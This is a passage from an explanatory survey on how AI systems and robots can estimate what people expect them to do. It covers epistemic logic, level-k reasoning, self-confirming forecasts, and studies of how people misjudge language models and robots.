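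If an AI only needs to know who believes what, and not how strongly, it can represent nested beliefs with much less computation. Dynamic epistemic logic describes a situation as a set of possible worlds connected by arrows. An arrow for Anne from one world to another means that, in the first world, she thinks she may be in the second. She believes whatever is true in all the worlds her arrows lead to. To find out what Anne thinks Sally believes, the program follows Anne's arrows and then Sally's, and it can use the same diagram for beliefs nested to any depth.

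When an agent acts, the program makes two copies of every world, one in which the action has happened and one in which it hasn't. Arrows for agents who saw the action stay within the first copy. Arrows for agents who missed it lead from the first copy to the second, so those agents keep their earlier beliefs.

In *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, Dissing and Bolander ran this method on Pepper, a humanoid robot, which watched people move coloured cubes between boxes. Fifty people who did not know the robot acted out a first-order false-belief story in 25 runs. The robot identified the false belief every time. In most runs, though, someone had to repeat an action that the cameras had missed, usually because a cube had moved too fast.

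They also invented a second-order task with three people. It starts with a red cube in box 1, and then:

1. A leaves the room.
2. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves.
3. C moves it back to box 1.
4. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again.

A and B now both correctly believe that the cube is in box 2, but each thinks the other believes it is in box 1. The robot answered correctly when asked where A thinks B believes the cube is, although nobody had programmed it for this story. The logic represents the story as ten actions, which could have turned one starting world into 1,024. The program dropped the worlds that no arrows reached, which left only four.

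Dissing and Bolander prove that their robot will pass any task of this kind, at any order, as long as it sees everything that happens. But the robot can't yet represent someone who discovers that she was wrong, and the method assumes that the robot has no false beliefs. The method also treats each belief as either held or not held, so it can't represent a driver who is 64% sure that the car will merge. It can't represent an estimate of h either, unless the AI adds a rule that turns people's beliefs about it into probabilities for its actions.

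### How many levels people use

An AI needs to reason only one level deeper than the people it is predicting. Economists have used a guessing game to measure how deeply people reason. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to, say, two thirds of the average. A player who expects the others to choose at random, with an average of about 50, should choose 33. A player who expects the others to choose 33 should choose 22, and the next step is 15. If everyone continued this reasoning forever, they would all choose 0.

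In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of students play this game for four rounds. In the first round, the average guess was about 37 when the target was two thirds of the average and about 27 when it was half. Many guesses were close to what one or two steps of reasoning would give. Two thirds of 37 is about 25, so a player who stopped after two steps would have come much closer to the target than one who reasoned all the way to 0. Guesses fell in later rounds, after players had seen the earlier results.

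In level-k models, level-0 players choose without strategy, often at random, and each higher level gives the best reply to the level just below. *Level-k thinking*, a chapter of an online textbook, says that players in guessing games are often a mixture of levels 1, 2 and 3. These levels don't correspond exactly to I-POMDP levels, because a level-0 agent in an I-POMDP already plans competently.

*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004) changed one assumption by having players expect a mixture of all the lower levels. Each player thinks nobody else reasons as far as she does. An earlier version of the work, *A cognitive hierarchy theory of one-shot games*, derives the proportion of players at each level from the idea that working memory makes each further step harder. This gives a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average number of steps.

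Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fits data from many games. At that average, 22% of players take no steps, 33% take one, 25% take two, 13% take three and 7% take more. In the guessing game, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to choose at random and 60% to choose 33. She therefore expects an average of 40 and chooses about 27, whereas a level-2 player would choose 22.

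Experiments in which two players take turns resemble one person facing one machine more closely than guessing games with a large group do. In a made-up game of this type, a token starts at A, and the players take turns either leaving it where it is, which ends the game, or moving it to the next position. The first player decides at A, the second at B, and the first again at C. The token's final position determines the first player's chance of winning a prize, and the second player wins if the first does not.

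| Final position | First player's chance | Second player's chance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% |
| B | 40% | 60% |
| C | 20% | 80% |
| D | 80% | 20% |

A short-sighted second player moves from B to C because 80% is better than 60%. The first player then moves to D and has an 80% chance. A second player who anticipates this stays at B. The first player should therefore move at A against a short-sighted opponent and stay there against one who anticipates her move at C, so her choice at A shows which kind of opponent she thinks she has.

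In *Modeling Human Recursive Reasoning*, Doshi, Qu and colleagues (2012) fitted I-POMDPs to data from sequential two-player games. When both players could gain or lose together, people used one or two levels of nesting, more often one. In a simpler game where one player's gain was the other's loss, most people assumed their opponents used one level and so used two themselves. How many levels people manage seems to depend on how hard the rest of the task is.

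*Stepwise training supports strategic second-order theory of mind in turn-taking games* tested three kinds of help in three-turn games. Starting with one-person games and working up to the full version improved players' decisions. A more realistic picture of the game didn't, and neither did asking players to predict the opponent's next decision before making their own.

*Modeling Deep Strategic Reasoning by Humans in Competitive Games* (Qu, Doshi and Goodie, 2012) looked at longer competitive games, in which some people's choices were consistent with three levels of recursion. Participants believed they were playing against a person, but their opponents actually followed one of three fixed strategies, which looked ahead by different amounts. Some participants worked out which strategy they faced, but generally slowly.

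Qu and colleagues modelled this by raising the strength of each observation to a power γ, where 1 is ordinary Bayesian learning and 0 is no learning. The best-fitting values for the three groups were 0.16, 0.05 and 0.22. At 0.05, people need about 20 observations to learn as much as an ordinary Bayesian learner would from one. The fitted model reproduced the groups' results closely. Against the deepest opponents, its mean squared error for how often people chose correctly was 0.0009, compared with 0.0082 for a model that only counts the opponent's past moves. If an AI simulated an observer who updates at full strength, that observer would probably learn much faster than players like these.

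In simulations, researchers can give agents more levels than most people use. Harmen de Weerd and colleagues had software agents with different orders of theory of mind compete in repeated games such as rock-paper-scissors. Suppose an opponent has been playing rock. An agent with no theory of mind expects more rock and plays paper. A first-order agent considers that the opponent may be predicting the agent's moves from its past play in the same way, and a second-order agent considers that the opponent may be reasoning at the first order. First- and second-order agents had clear advantages over simpler opponents, but Brooks and Szafir cite this work as evidence of diminishing returns beyond the second order.

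Brooks and Szafir note that people tend to use first-order reasoning but raise their level in competitive games against opponents they recognise as more sophisticated. This happened in the Mod game, a version of rock-paper-scissors with many more moves, when people knew they were playing against second- and third-order software. This complicates prediction for an AI, because users who learn that it models them may stop reasoning at the level it has assumed.

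### One level too many or too few

A robot and a nurse reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. Each wants to go if the other waits, and to wait if the other goes. Say that a level-0 agent always goes. A level-1 nurse expects the robot to go, so she waits. A level-2 nurse thinks the robot is at level 1 and will wait for her, so she goes.

| Nurse's real level | Level the robot assumes | h(robot goes) | ĥ(robot goes) | Result |
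|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | The robot goes and she waits |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Both wait |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Both go and block the doorway |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | The robot waits and she goes |

If the robot assumes one level too many, nobody moves, and if it assumes one too few, they collide. Either way, ĥ is as wrong as it can be. An error of two levels would do no harm here because the answers alternate from one level to the next.

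In the guessing game, misjudging the depth by one level is less serious, and the error shrinks as the depth increases. The best guesses for levels 1 to 4 are about 33, 22, 15 and 10, so someone who confuses levels 3 and 4 is off by only 5. Getting the depth right therefore matters most when a small change in what one side expects reverses the other side's best action.

The robot can keep a probability for each level the nurse might be reasoning at, and update these probabilities as she speeds up or slows down. But an I-POMDP agent at level l has no models of agents at level l or above. If the nurse reasons at one of those levels, the agent has to explain her behaviour with a shallower model, and may become confident in that wrong model. Adding a level to the agent raises this limit by one but doesn't remove it.

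### When people learn from what the AI does

Game theorists often avoid choosing a depth by looking for an equilibrium, in which everyone's expectations are correct and nobody wants to change what they do. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi prefer a fixed depth partly because a game can have several equilibria, and an agent can't work out from the theory which one the others have in mind. But an AI that meets the same people every day can reach something like an equilibrium without anyone calculating it. It acts on its estimate of what they expect, and they adjust their expectations when they see what it does.

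Economists discussed a similar loop in the 1950s, when they asked whether a published forecast could still be correct after people reacted to it. A forecast of high crop prices may persuade farmers to plant more, which lowers the price. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, argued that a correct public forecast can still exist. Herbert Simon (1954) made the same argument for election polls in *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions*.

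Their argument works for any quantity between 0 and 1. Let f(p) be the result when the published forecast is p. At p = 0 the result can't be lower than the forecast, and at p = 1 it can't be higher. If f is continuous, so that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump, then the result must equal the forecast for at least one value of p, called a fixed point. This proves that a fixed point exists, but a forecaster has to know f to find it.

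Suppose an AI does X with probability 0.9 − 0.6p when people expect X with probability p. It likes doing X but holds back when people are expecting it, as a delivery robot might vary its route to keep a corridor from filling up with people who have come to meet it. At the fixed point,

p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.9 and p = 0.5625

If the AI announces that it will do X 56.25% of the time and people believe it, the announcement is true. If it announces 90% and they believe that, it does X only 36% of the time.

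People can also get there without an announcement. In this example, they start out certain that the AI won't do X, and after each round they expect X at the frequency they just saw. For simplicity, the AI knows what they expect, so ĥ equals h.

| Round | People expect X with probability | The AI does X with probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.684 |
| 4 | 0.684 | 0.490 |
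| 5 | 0.490 | 0.606 |

Expectations overshoot the fixed point each time, but the error shrinks to 60% of its previous size with every round, and after eight rounds it is below 0.01. If people moved only halfway towards what they saw, they would get that close in three rounds, going from 0 to 0.45, 0.54 and 0.558. If they moved only 5% of the way, they would need 49 rounds.

The sequence in the table would be the same if nobody acted and the two sides only reasoned about each other, starting from a level-0 expectation of 0, because each level of reasoning applies the same formula once more. Since the errors shrink, an AI that misjudges the level by one makes a large mistake near the start, where consecutive answers are 0.9 and 0.36, and a smaller one later, where they are 0.490 and 0.606. In the example of the nurse at the doorway, the errors never shrink, so misjudging the level matters at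 every depth.

Once expectations have settled, people expect exactly what the AI does. An AI that used its self-prediction as ĥ would then be right, although it would have been badly wrong in the first round. This is a reason to expect second-order prediction to be most useful with new users or after the AI's behaviour has changed.

People can also settle on correct expectations while the AI stays wrong about them. Suppose the AI's estimate of what people expect, ĥ, is always 0.2 too high, so that it does X with probability 0.9 − 0.6(p + 0.2). At the new fixed point, people expect X with probability 0.4875, which is how often the AI does it, but ĥ is 0.6875. The AI would conclude that people overestimate how often it does X, and it would keep holding back for no reason.

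By contrast, an AI that always does what people expect has more than one self-confirming outcome. If people expect the robot to wait at the lift, it waits, and if they expect it to go straight in, it does. Either expectation proves correct, so the outcome depends on what people happened to expect at the start. They may also dislike that outcome. If someone expected her delivery robot to block the doorway, it would do so every morning, even though its second-order predictions were perfect.

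An AI that always does the opposite of what people expect has no deterministic fixed point, because it does Y when they are sure it will do X, and vice versa. It can have a fixed point if it randomises. If people expect X with probability p and the AI does X with probability 1 − p, the fixed point is 0.5, where the expected and actual probabilities match. But if people start at p = 0 and fully adopt the probability they last saw, their expectation alternates between 0 and 1 forever. It reaches 0.5 only if they adjust more gradually.

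### Scriven's contrary agent

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven imagined a predictor who knows all the relevant facts and laws and has enough computing ability to work out what someone will do. The person being predicted wants to be unpredictable and has the same knowledge and ability, so he repeats the predictor's calculation and does something else. Scriven concluded that such a person's choice is unpredictable even if everything he does has a cause.

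David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that the predictor and the avoider cannot both have enough computing ability to finish their calculations. The predictor has to work through everything the avoider will calculate, but the avoider's calculation includes a copy of the predictor's, so he has to work through everything the predictor will calculate. Suppose each needs one minute more than the other. A predictor with 11 minutes can succeed against an avoider who takes 10, but an avoider with 12 can escape that predictor. There may be a good enough predictor for any given avoider, and vice versa, but no pair of times is long enough for both.

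Their reply seems right, and it makes Scriven's limit depend on who has more computation and information. An AI will often have far more computation than its user, who usually can't reproduce its estimate of what she expects. A contrary user may therefore be quite predictable unless the AI tells her its prediction, in which case she can do the opposite without calculating anything.

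## How real people predict an AI, and models learned from their predictions

Most users aren't trying to outwit an AI, so Scriven's contrary agent is a rare problem. A more common problem is that people don't predict an AI by comparing how well each action would serve each goal, the way the noisy-rational observer does. They seem to start from what they would do themselves, then adjust for what they have seen the AI do or heard about it. An AI can use data on these habits to correct its estimate ĥ, or learn a whole observer model from data instead of assuming one.

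### People expect an AI to choose as they would

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), He, Shorrer and Xia asked 300 people in the United States to make nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then asked the same people what GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, would choose on average when acting for a human user. Participants earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer.

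| Problem | Average person's choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens to give away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens to bet, out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Number chosen in the guessing game | 51 | 49 | 24 |

In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also leaned towards their own choices, so people who gave away more tokens expected GPT-4o to give away more. He and colleagues describe both tendencies with one formula:

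predicted choice = ρ · own choice + (1 − ρ) · average person's choice + r · (AI's choice − average person's choice)

ρ measures how strongly people project their own preferences onto the AI, and r is the fraction of the actual difference between AI and human behaviour that they anticipate. Someone with correct expectations would have ρ = 0 and r = 1. Across the problems, the estimates ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 for ρ and from 0.08 to 0.20 for r. In the problem where 100 tokens could be given away, ρ was about 0.35 and r about 0.20. Someone who would give 50 tokens therefore expects GPT-4o to give about 40, and someone who would give nothing expects it to give about 22.

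These results are evidence against the egocentric baseline, which assumes that people expect an AI to do whatever it predicts it will do. With this baseline, GPT-4o would have overestimated the average expectation in this problem by 17 tokens, even if it had predicted its own behavior perfectly. Assuming that people expect it to act like an average person would have given an error of only 4 tokens. Knowing the particular user's preferences would help a little more. Judging by the published averages and spreads, people's own choices account for 8% to 25% of the variation in their predictions, depending on the problem.

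To check whether participants were just repeating their own earlier answers, He and colleagues also asked them for a prediction about giving from 200 tokens, a choice they had not faced themselves. The amounts participants had given in the other problems still predicted their answers, much better than the amounts they had gambled did. Participants therefore seem to have projected their generosity, not just a remembered number.

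People who used AI more often did not predict more accurately. Another 300 people predicted other participants' choices instead of GPT-4o's. They projected their own preferences about as strongly but were more accurate, presumably because a guess close to the human average is a good one when the subject is human.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may choose differently. He et al. expect self-projection to last longer than the error in people's average prediction, because it doesn't depend on what the AI does. If people with different preferences each expect the same AI to choose as they would, most of them have to be wrong.

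An earlier experiment with the guessing game produced an error in the opposite direction. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play in groups of three, with a target of two thirds of the average. The students chose 29 on average against two other students, and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. The difference came mainly from the strongest strategic reasoners, about a sixth of the group. Students who chose 0 explained that they expected the models to reason well or, to the researchers' surprise, to cooperate.

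A player who chooses 23 hoping to hit the target exactly must expect the two opponents to average about 40. Both models were 2023 versions, and both chose 50. These students seem to have expected lower numbers than the models chose, whereas the participants in the GPT-4o experiment expected much higher ones. The error depends on the model, and probably on the people too, so an AI can't correct its estimate of h with a fixed rule such as "people think I am more rational than I am".

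The students' mistake did not hurt their results, because any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50. The students therefore could not tell from winning whether they had predicted the models well, although they could look up the models' choices at the end of the experiment.

### What people conclude from one answer

People often decide whether to trust an AI with a task after seeing how it did on a different one. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this inference the human generalization function. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw a model's answer to another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples, with questions from 79 tasks that included law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

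People did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions. The researchers therefore trained a program during the survey to find pairs more likely to change people's minds, and used those more often.

BERT, a small language model from 2018, learned to predict which pairs would lead people to revise their estimates. Given one pair that changed people's estimates and one that did not, BERT scored the first higher about 81% of the time. A model given only whether the earlier answer was correct did so 60% of the time, and GPT-4, given ten examples, did so 64% of the time. By BERT's estimate, people revise their expectations more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%).

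Some of these inferences would be sensible if the AI's abilities resembled a person's. In one case, people saw Llama 2, a language model from Meta, correctly calculate an economic quantity. This made them more confident that it would get a short sum right, but it got the sum wrong.

Such inferences can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user sees that the first model fails at everything except arithmetic, so she gives it 10 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. She concludes that the second model can do any mathematics and gives it 10 questions of each of the three kinds. It gets 10 of the 30 wrong, so it is less accurate than the first model on the questions she gives it.

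The researchers looked for this effect in real models by comparing the answers of eight language models with BERT's estimates of what people would expect. Their score penalizes misplaced confidence more heavily when mistakes are more serious. For users who rely on a model whenever they are more than 50% sure of it, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569. For users who need to be 99% sure, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the much smaller Alpaca model scored highest, at 0.392.

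That gap is small, and it depends on estimated beliefs and a sample of 500 question pairs. People don't seem to automatically form better expectations of a better model, but the evidence that they form worse ones is weaker.

He and colleagues derive a similar danger mathematically. Suppose a user's own guesses are typically off by 10, and she anticipates only half of the AI's error (r = 0.5). If the AI is off by 22, she believes it is off by 11 and decides for herself. If its developers reduce the error to 18, she believes it is off by 9 and hands over the decision, so the error in her decisions rises from 10 to 18 even though the AI has improved.

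Research suggests that people form one general opinion of an AI and apply it to everything. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that beliefs about an AI's reliability carry over between tasks.

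This seems to conflict with the finding that most pairs of questions leave people's estimates unchanged. Perhaps a single answer from an unfamiliar model is too little evidence to change a general opinion. If so, an AI could use the user's overall opinion of it as its starting estimate for a new task, and revise that estimate most after an obvious mistake.

A general opinion of an AI is a poor guide to how it will perform if its abilities are uneven. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes models that answer one prompt correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to a similar one, and users can't tell in advance where the weak spots are. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), some participants tested an AI partner on moves that seemed obvious before deciding when to rely on it. But if the AI's abilities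 are uneven, passing an easy test may be weak evidence of how it will do on anything else.

Expectations can also change without visibly changing what people do. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), some participants used an AI tool that made mistakes on easy tasks, and others used one that made them on hard tasks. There was some evidence that the difficulty of the tasks it failed affected how well people expected the tool to perform, but it had no significant effect on how much they relied on it. An AI that looked only at reliance might therefore miss a change in h.

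An AI's explanations of its answers don't seem to help people predict it much. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers to follow-up questions, first without and then with its explanation of an earlier answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61% to 63%. When the follow-up question reversed an assumption in the original question, accuracy was 36% without explanations and 40% with them, both worse than guessing. After explaining an answer, an AI should probably expect its user to predict it more confidently but not much more accurately.

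### What people expect from a description

People also have expectations of an AI before they see it do anything. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) asked 80 people to design a chatbot that could support someone through difficult times. Each participant wrote a system prompt, the standing instructions for the model. Before talking to the chatbot, they rated what they expected it to be like on eight scales, such as sycophantic to honest.

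The researchers compared these ratings with scores from inside a small Llama model. For each trait, they ran the model with instructions to show the trait and with instructions to show its opposite, and averaged its activations (the numbers its network computes as it runs) for each set of instructions. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for that trait. A system prompt's score depends on how far the activations it produces point in that direction.

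Participants' ratings correlated with the scores, at 0.68 for empathy. But participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual and honest than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic. They misjudged 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse.

"Eleven of fifteen" makes the result sound broader than it is, because participants gave only eight ratings and the researchers split each scale into two traits. Overestimating honesty and underestimating sycophancy are therefore the same mistake counted twice. The biggest error was about seriousness, which is neither good nor bad, and people slightly underestimated how respectful their chatbots would be.

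The scores are an imperfect measure of behaviour. The researchers set the top of each scale using prompts written to bring out the trait as strongly as possible, so an ordinary prompt may score low even if its author has a realistic picture of the chatbot. They acknowledge that converting the ratings may have made people's predictions look too extreme. Nobody checked how honest or sycophantic the chatbots were in conversation. The correlations are more trustworthy than the average errors because they don't depend on lining up the two scales.

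Half of the participants saw a chart of their chatbot's scores before talking to it. Afterwards, they trusted it more than the others did (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7), but were no more confident that they could predict unintended behaviour. As with GPT-4's explanations, information about the AI improved people's feelings about it more than their ability to predict it.

Most users never write a system prompt, but they hear other people describe AI. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three groups each watched a different video, less than five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions. A fourth group saw no video. All 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities.

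The companion video raised ratings for cognitive capacities, such as remembering things, to 5.00 from an average of 4.47 in the other groups. It also raised ratings for emotional capacities, such as having intentions, from 1.62 to 2.15, but made no difference to ratings for bodily capacities, such as feeling tired. Chen and colleagues found much the same effect nine months later in a new group of 604 people.

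The new group also answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, whichever video they had seen. The machine video lowered agreement only when Theta contradicted itself. People who had watched it agreed with 57% of those answers, compared with 62% across all the groups.

The results suggest that a product's marketing could change what users think an AI is without much changing how they treat its answers. If an AI's only information about a user were that she thought of it as a companion, it would have little reason to change its estimate of what she expects it to get right. However, neither believing that an AI has intentions nor agreeing with its answers is a prediction of what it will do.

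### Compressing movements into a few patterns

If people's expectations follow regular patterns, an AI could try to learn them from data. Parekh and colleagues do this for a robot's movements, assuming that people predict in coarse patterns.

Their model is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then uses the code to produce an output. It works in three steps:

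1. The encoder takes the recent trajectory of both cars, which is a list of their positions and velocities, and turns it into d numbers.
2. The model quantises these numbers. It squeezes each one into the range from −1 to 1, then rounds it to one of L evenly spaced levels.
3. The decoder takes the resulting code and the cars' current positions, and outputs the robot's next few actions.

With d = 3 and L = 2, each number becomes either −1 or 1, so there are only 2³ = 8 possible codes. If the encoder produces (0.8, −0.3, 1.5), the code is (1, −1, 1). A slightly different trajectory might give (0.4, −0.9, 2.0), which becomes the same code. The decoder receives the same code for both trajectories, so its prediction has to suit both. The network therefore comes to use its few codes for broad types of behaviour.

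Training adjusts the network to reduce two errors, or losses. The prediction loss compares the decoder's output with the n actions that the robot took next:

prediction loss = (1/n) · Σ (actual action − decoded action)²

The reconstruction loss applies the same formula to an earlier moment, chosen at random from the trajectory the encoder has already seen. The decoder receives the positions at that moment and the code for the whole trajectory, and must reconstruct the actions that followed. A code that described only the end of a merge would produce a high loss, so training favours codes that represent the complete manoeuvre.

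Rounding makes training difficult because neural networks learn by measuring how a small change in each number would affect the loss, and a small change before rounding usually makes no difference afterwards. Parekh and colleagues use a standard trick, the straight-through estimator, which passes the decoder's corrections back to the encoder as if there had been no rounding.

They first trained the model on 2,000 simulated encounters on a highway and 2,000 in an area with obstacles and four possible goals. To see what a code meant, they kept it fixed, ran the decoder from many positions and drew arrows showing where the robot would go from each one. On the highway, the arrows merged left for one code, went straight for another and merged right for a third. In the other setting, the codes mostly corresponded to different goals.

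Both losses compare the output with what the robot actually did, and the training data include no human predictions. Only the rounding makes the output an estimate of h rather than an ordinary forecast of the robot's behavior. The model can therefore represent a vague expectation but cannot learn a mistaken one. For example, it could not learn that someone thinks the robot's hand is too big to fit between two objects, as one of Dragan and Srinivasa's participants thought.

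### Comparing the model with people's predictions

Parekh and colleagues then tested the model on 22 people from two universities. Participants did ten trials in each setting. In each trial they watched four complete encounters and a short piece of a fifth, then predicted the robot's next three actions from five different starting positions.

The researchers trained their own model and a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the same data, then compared both models' predictions with people's. Like the researchers' model, a VAE compresses trajectories, but its codes can take any value on a continuous scale, so it can preserve finer differences.

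The measure was alignment error, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the movement the person predicts and the movement the model predicts. It is 0 if the two directions are the same, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. A difference of 30 degrees gives an error of 0.13. The measure ignores speed, so the error is 0 even if the person expects a slow movement to the left and the model predicts a fast one.

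The model with discrete codes had a significantly lower error than the VAE in both settings, but it still mixed up some patterns. For instance, one of its codes led to the goal at the bottom right, while some participants expected the robot to go to the bottom left.

This is direct evidence about ĥ, because the researchers compared it with predictions people had made. But they left out the egocentric baseline, in which the robot assumes that people expect what it plans to do. The robot knows its own policy, and participants had just watched four examples of its behavior, so this baseline might have matched their predictions fairly well. The study shows that discrete codes did better than continuous ones, but not that either did better than the baseline.

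Parekh and colleagues also tested the model on recordings of real traffic at roundabouts and intersections. They treated one car as the robot and had each model predict that car's next action from one second of movement. The discrete model again had the lower error. But they measured this error against what the car did next, because the recordings don't include what other drivers expected. The test therefore measures ordinary motion forecasting and is much weaker evidence about second-order prediction.

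The traffic result suggests another explanation for the study with 22 people. Parekh and colleagues argue that their model does better because people predict coarsely, whereas the VAE makes precise predictions like a robot's. In traffic, however, the coarse model also predicted real movements better. It may therefore have matched the participants because both predicted the robot accurately. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need cases where people expect one thing and the robot does another.

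### Learning from people's guesses

Researchers could train a model on people's answers instead of relying on compression to make it more like a person. *SLOT-V* (Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) describes a method for this that uses the guesses about a robot's goal that legibility experiments already collect.

SLOT-V scores every possible goal. A neural network rates how strongly each point along the movement, measured relative to the goal, suggests that the robot is heading for that goal. The sum of these ratings is the goal's score, and the softmax formula turns the goals' scores into probabilities. Because the network rates each goal separately, it can handle scenes with more or fewer goals than the scenes it was trained on.

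Training pulls these probabilities towards the proportions of people who guessed each goal. Suppose the network scores goal A at 1.4 and goal B at 0, giving them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If only 60% of viewers guess A, the loss is 0.78, and it would fall to 0.67 if A's probability were 0.6. Training therefore lowers A's score. This would correct the type of error in the earlier example of the robot heading for A or B, where the AI treated a step to the left as stronger evidence than the person did.

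So far, though, the labels have come from hand-written observer models rather than people. Wallkötter and colleagues simulated a robot arm reaching for cubes and rated 100,000 random movements using four such models, including the one from Dragan's work on legibility. They then checked whether SLOT-V could reproduce these ratings.

In scenes with new arrangements of cubes, the network imitated the observer models with 88% to 100% accuracy, depending on the model. T-REX, a method that learns from rankings of which movement is better, reached 78% to 88%. The result shows that one network can represent several different theories of what people expect, but not which theory is right.

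| Model | What it learned from | What it predicts | What the researchers compared it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, in the work of Vafa and colleagues | 18,480 responses from people | Whether a person will revise her expectation | People's responses to other pairs of questions |
| The discrete autoencoder of Parekh and colleagues | A robot's actions | Which way a person expects the robot to move | Predictions by 22 people, and real traffic |
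| SLOT-V, by Wallkötter and colleagues | Ratings by hand-written observer models | Which goal a person will infer | More ratings by the same observer models |

Only BERT, of the three, learned from people's answers. It predicts whether people will change their minds about a model's correctness, not what they expect a robot to do next.

SLOT-V needed about 10,000 examples to reach 80% accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues consider too many for people to label. That seems too pessimistic, because Vafa and colleagues collected almost twice as many responses online and paid $2.50 for every 15, or about 17 cents each. At that rate, one guess for each of 10,000 movements would cost about $1,700, and ten guesses each about $17,000. This is a lot for a small laboratory but very little for a company that makes autonomous cars.

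Labels like these would still describe a group. If 60% of viewers guess that the robot is going to A, each viewer may be 60% sure of A, or 60% of them may be certain of A and the rest certain of B. SLOT-V would learn the same probability in both cases. For a robot facing one person, 0.6 would be a good estimate of her confidence in A in the first case but badly wrong in the second, where she is certain of either A or B. The robot needs evidence from her to find out what she expects.

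## Reading a person's expectations from what they do

That evidence can come from how she moves, such as how much room she gives a robotic arm as she walks past. Brooks and Szafir turned this idea into a calculation that reverses the roles of the noisy-rational observer, so that the robot watches the person and tries to work out what she thinks it will do.

### From a detour to an expectation

The robot starts with a list of views she might have of it. Each view, m, gives a probability for every robot action in every situation. The robot then solves her planning problem as it would look to someone who held that view. The value of her move a in situation s is

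Q(s, a | m) = Σ P(r | s, m) · [R(s, a, r) + γ · Σ T(s, a, r, s′) · V(s′ | m)]

The outer sum is over the robot's possible actions r, and the inner sum is over the next states s′. The result is the Q-value from ordinary planning, calculated with her rewards and averaged over what she thinks the robot will do.

The softmax formula turns these values into probabilities for her moves. The probability of a whole path is the product of the probabilities of its moves, and Bayes' rule gives

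P(m | path) is proportional to P(m) · P(a₁ | s₁, m) · P(a₂ | s₂, m) · …

In a made-up example, a person can pass close to a robot or go round it. Going round has a value of −1 to her because of the extra effort, a collision has a value of −5, and passing safely has a value of 0. If she thinks passing close carries a 40% chance of collision, its expected value is −2, so she will usually go round. The table uses the four views from Brooks and Szafir's experiment, each with a starting probability of 25%.

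| Her view of the robot | Chance of collision if she passes close | Value of passing close | Probability that she goes round | Probability of this view after one detour | After three detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays still | 0% | 0 | 0.27 | 13% | 2% |
| It is heading for a fixed place | 0% | 0 | 0.27 | 13% | 2% |
| It moves at random | 40% | −2 | 0.73 | 34% | 35% |
| It is chasing her | 60% | −3 | 0.88 | 41% | 61% |

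The robot computes ĥ by averaging the views' predictions, weighting each by the view's probability. Its estimate of how strongly she expects it to move into her path rises from 0.25 to 0.38 after one detour and to 0.51 after three. Unlike the open-loop calculation, this one doesn't require the robot to know what she has seen.

It assumes that her view stays the same while she walks, and that she doesn't attribute beliefs to the robot. Thellman and de Graaf report in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that people also explain robots' behaviour by attributing beliefs about beliefs to them. If she thinks the robot is counting on her to step aside, her view is not on the list.

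### Testing the calculation on 92 people

Brooks and Szafir recruited 102 people online to move a character across a grid, past a virtual robot, to one of three goals on the top row. The participant and the robot took turns. The robot stayed still in one condition, moved at random in another, headed for the participant's starting position in a third, and chased the participant in the last.

Before each condition, Brooks and Szafir explained the robot's strategy and gave participants a practice run. They then showed a sample position and asked which way the robot would move next. Anyone who answered wrongly went back to the explanation. The researchers could therefore be fairly sure what each participant expected, which they needed to know to score the program's answers.

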